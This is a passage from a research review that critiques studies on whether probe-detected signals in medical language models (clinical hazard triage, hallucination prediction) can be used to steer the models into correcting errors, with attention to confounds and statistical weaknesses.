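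This imbalance can't explain the whole result. About 30% of the pairs of one hazard and one benign case come from the same source. Even if the probe ranked every pair from different sources correctly, it would need to rank about 94% of the same-source pairs correctly to reach 0.982. It must have picked up something that distinguishes hazards from benign cases within a source.

The probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary. Hidden states from the first layer, averaged over the message, already gave an AUROC of 0.964. The model has done so little processing by then that a classifier using only the words might do almost as well, but Basu and colleagues don't report one. The probe also learned what the physicians counted as a hazard from hundreds of cases they had labelled. Privacy concerns and failure to take prescriptions as directed make up 37 of the 132 written hazards. Qwen had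 no access to these labels, so it may have interpreted such a message correctly without treating it as urgent.

The headline gap of 53 percentage points comes from subtracting the model's 45% detection rate from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. These are different quantities, since AUROC measures ranking over all thresholds and the detection rate depends on a single one. The 45% is also an underestimate, because Basu and colleagues searched each reply for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed replies that advised a care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. A more flexible search put Qwen's detection rate at 73% and reduced the number of misses from 79 to 39.

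So about half of the supposed errors were correct replies with unexpected wording. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because they used the same search before and after each edit. But they computed their vectors from the difference between replies the search counted as caught and replies it counted as missed. Such a vector could partly represent a way of phrasing advice, and adding it could turn a miss into a catch just by changing "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor".

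They also appear to have computed the layer-23 vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which tends to make the result look better. The table leaves out the benign cases, so some of the gain may come from recommending urgent care more often in general, which would raise false alarms.

Basu and colleagues steered with a vector that separates caught hazards from missed ones, with an AUROC of 0.814, rather than with the direction that detected hazards so well. The vector's cosine similarity to the direction between hazards and benign cases is 0.50. The study therefore shows that steering can be weak in a model where a probe detects hazards well, but it doesn't test whether steering with that probe's own direction would work.

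### Whether the edits were fair tests

It is suspicious that SAE steering changed nothing at all. Doubling the feature values and editing random features also had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that the information bypassed the edit through the residual stream, but they edited the residual stream itself, and single-layer edits at layers 22 and 23 did change Qwen's replies. The SAE edit may have been too weak, or a software error may have kept it from reaching the model's computation.

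The SAE was also poor. Basu and colleagues found no existing SAE for Qwen, so they trained their own on about 63,000 tokens from the test cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, which is not very sparse. The null result is therefore weak evidence of what a good SAE could do.

Before any edits, Steerling-8B had almost no triage ability. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases, so many of its correct detections were probably luck. If it answered the written hazards again without an edit, with a 36% chance of flagging each one, it would fix about 30 of the 85 misses and break about 30 of the 47 correct detections. The random concept edits had a similar effect, fixing 26 and breaking 29. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline replies at random and mention a deterministic setting only for the two mean-difference experiments, so much of the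 apparent effect of the edits may be ordinary variation between runs. A second run without edits would have measured that variation.

Basu and colleagues also describe Steerling's concepts differently from its developer. They call all 33,732 named concepts medical, but *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gives legal, medical, politeness and apology as examples of concept labels, and the developer's demonstrations include one for disputes between tenants and landlords. The 20 concepts in each edit may have had little to do with clinical danger. They averaged 0.053 in caught hazards and 0.051 in missed ones, so the edits had hardly any difference to restore.

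Basu and colleagues also found that 99.92% of concept values were below 0.01 and concluded that the concepts contribute very little to the model's output. But the remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts per case, a plausible number for a short message. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to each token. That figure includes about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the clinical edits did not change, so the named concepts could still contribute little.

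Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, notes that Steerling-8B is a base model not trained to follow instructions, which makes it a strange choice for a test made up of instructions. Guide Labs also adds concepts only at positions where the model has not yet chosen a token, while Basu and colleagues overwrote them at every position. In Nguyen's test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, Guide Labs' method raised a judge's score for the presence of the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. This is the developer's own evaluation and measures topic rather than accuracy, but the results make it likely that Steerling's concepts affect its text.

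### Neurons that predict medical hallucinations

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, asked a similar question about individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward part of each layer. They tested three medical language models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 21,000 questions per model from four medical datasets. They applied a logistic probe to the neurons of one layer, around the point where the answer begins, to predict whether the answer would be wrong.

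The probes scored between 0.77 and 0.86, and 500 random neurons did about as well as carefully selected ones. To test whether they could control hallucination, Vankadaru and colleagues changed the activity of the neurons most associated with it, and also tried the mean-difference and first-principal-component directions. They computed the directions on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

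The edits had very little effect. Editing the selected neurons changed the output measure by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero (−0.0002 to 0.0096). None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for the selected neurons after correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinations, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

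The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because the datasets have very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA, for example, answered 75% of the MedQA questions wrongly but only 7% of those from the artificial part of PubMedQA. The table's "dataset only" column, calculated from the reported error counts, shows what a detector would score if it used only the dataset each question came from. The last two columns show how well probes did within the two multiple-choice datasets, which contain nearly three quarters of the questions.

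| Model | Probe, all data | Dataset only | Probe, MedMCQA | Probe, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, recognising the dataset could account for almost all of the score. There was little hallucination signal to use for steering, so the failure to steer these models is not surprising.

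Llama-3.1 provides much better evidence. Its probes worked well within each dataset, and it gave nearly 3,000 wrong answers on MedQA, about 600 of which would fall in the test data. Steering still did not significantly outperform the controls. This supports the claim that a signal that helps detect errors may not help correct them, at least for edits at one layer. The signal probably represents how hard the question is for the model, and changing it to make the question seem easier doesn't give the model the answer.

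### Stronger and input-dependent edits

These edits may have been too weak, but more strength seems to help only if the direction already has some of the right effect. When Basu and colleagues raised the strength of the layer-23 vector from 1 to 10, the number of misses fixed rose from 5 to 19. In Vankadaru and colleagues' tests, however, accuracy stayed flat as the strength increased. Strong edits also do damage. In *AxBench*, replies became less relevant to the instruction as the strength rose, for every steering method. When O'Neill and colleagues pushed hardest against hallucination, most of the summaries became repetitive.

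Edits that depend on the input have worked better than fixed ones. On TruthfulQA, contrast vectors and LoRRA, which learns from them, raised accuracy more than a fixed reading vector did, although the test only ranked prewritten answers. This doesn't show that better detection gives better correction, because both methods start from the model's response to an instruction to be truthful, not from a direction chosen for its AUROC. Prompting and fine-tuning, which steered best in *AxBench*, don't use such a direction either.

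Detection can still improve correction by identifying which answers to edit. At its best setting, Basu and colleagues' vector fixed 24% of missed hazards and broke 6% of correct detections. If we take those rates at face value and apply the vector to every case, it fixes more than it breaks only when the model misses more than about 20% of hazards. For a model that misses 100 of 1,000 hazards, it would fix about 24 misses and break about 55 correct detections.

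If a detector flagged 80% of the misses and 10% of the correct detections, using the vector to edit only the flagged cases would fix about 19 misses and break about 6 correct detections. That would turn a net loss of 31 into a net gain of about 14. A better detector would increase the gain, even if its own direction were useless for steering. This assumes that the edit works equally well on flagged and unflagged cases, which Basu and colleagues did not measure.
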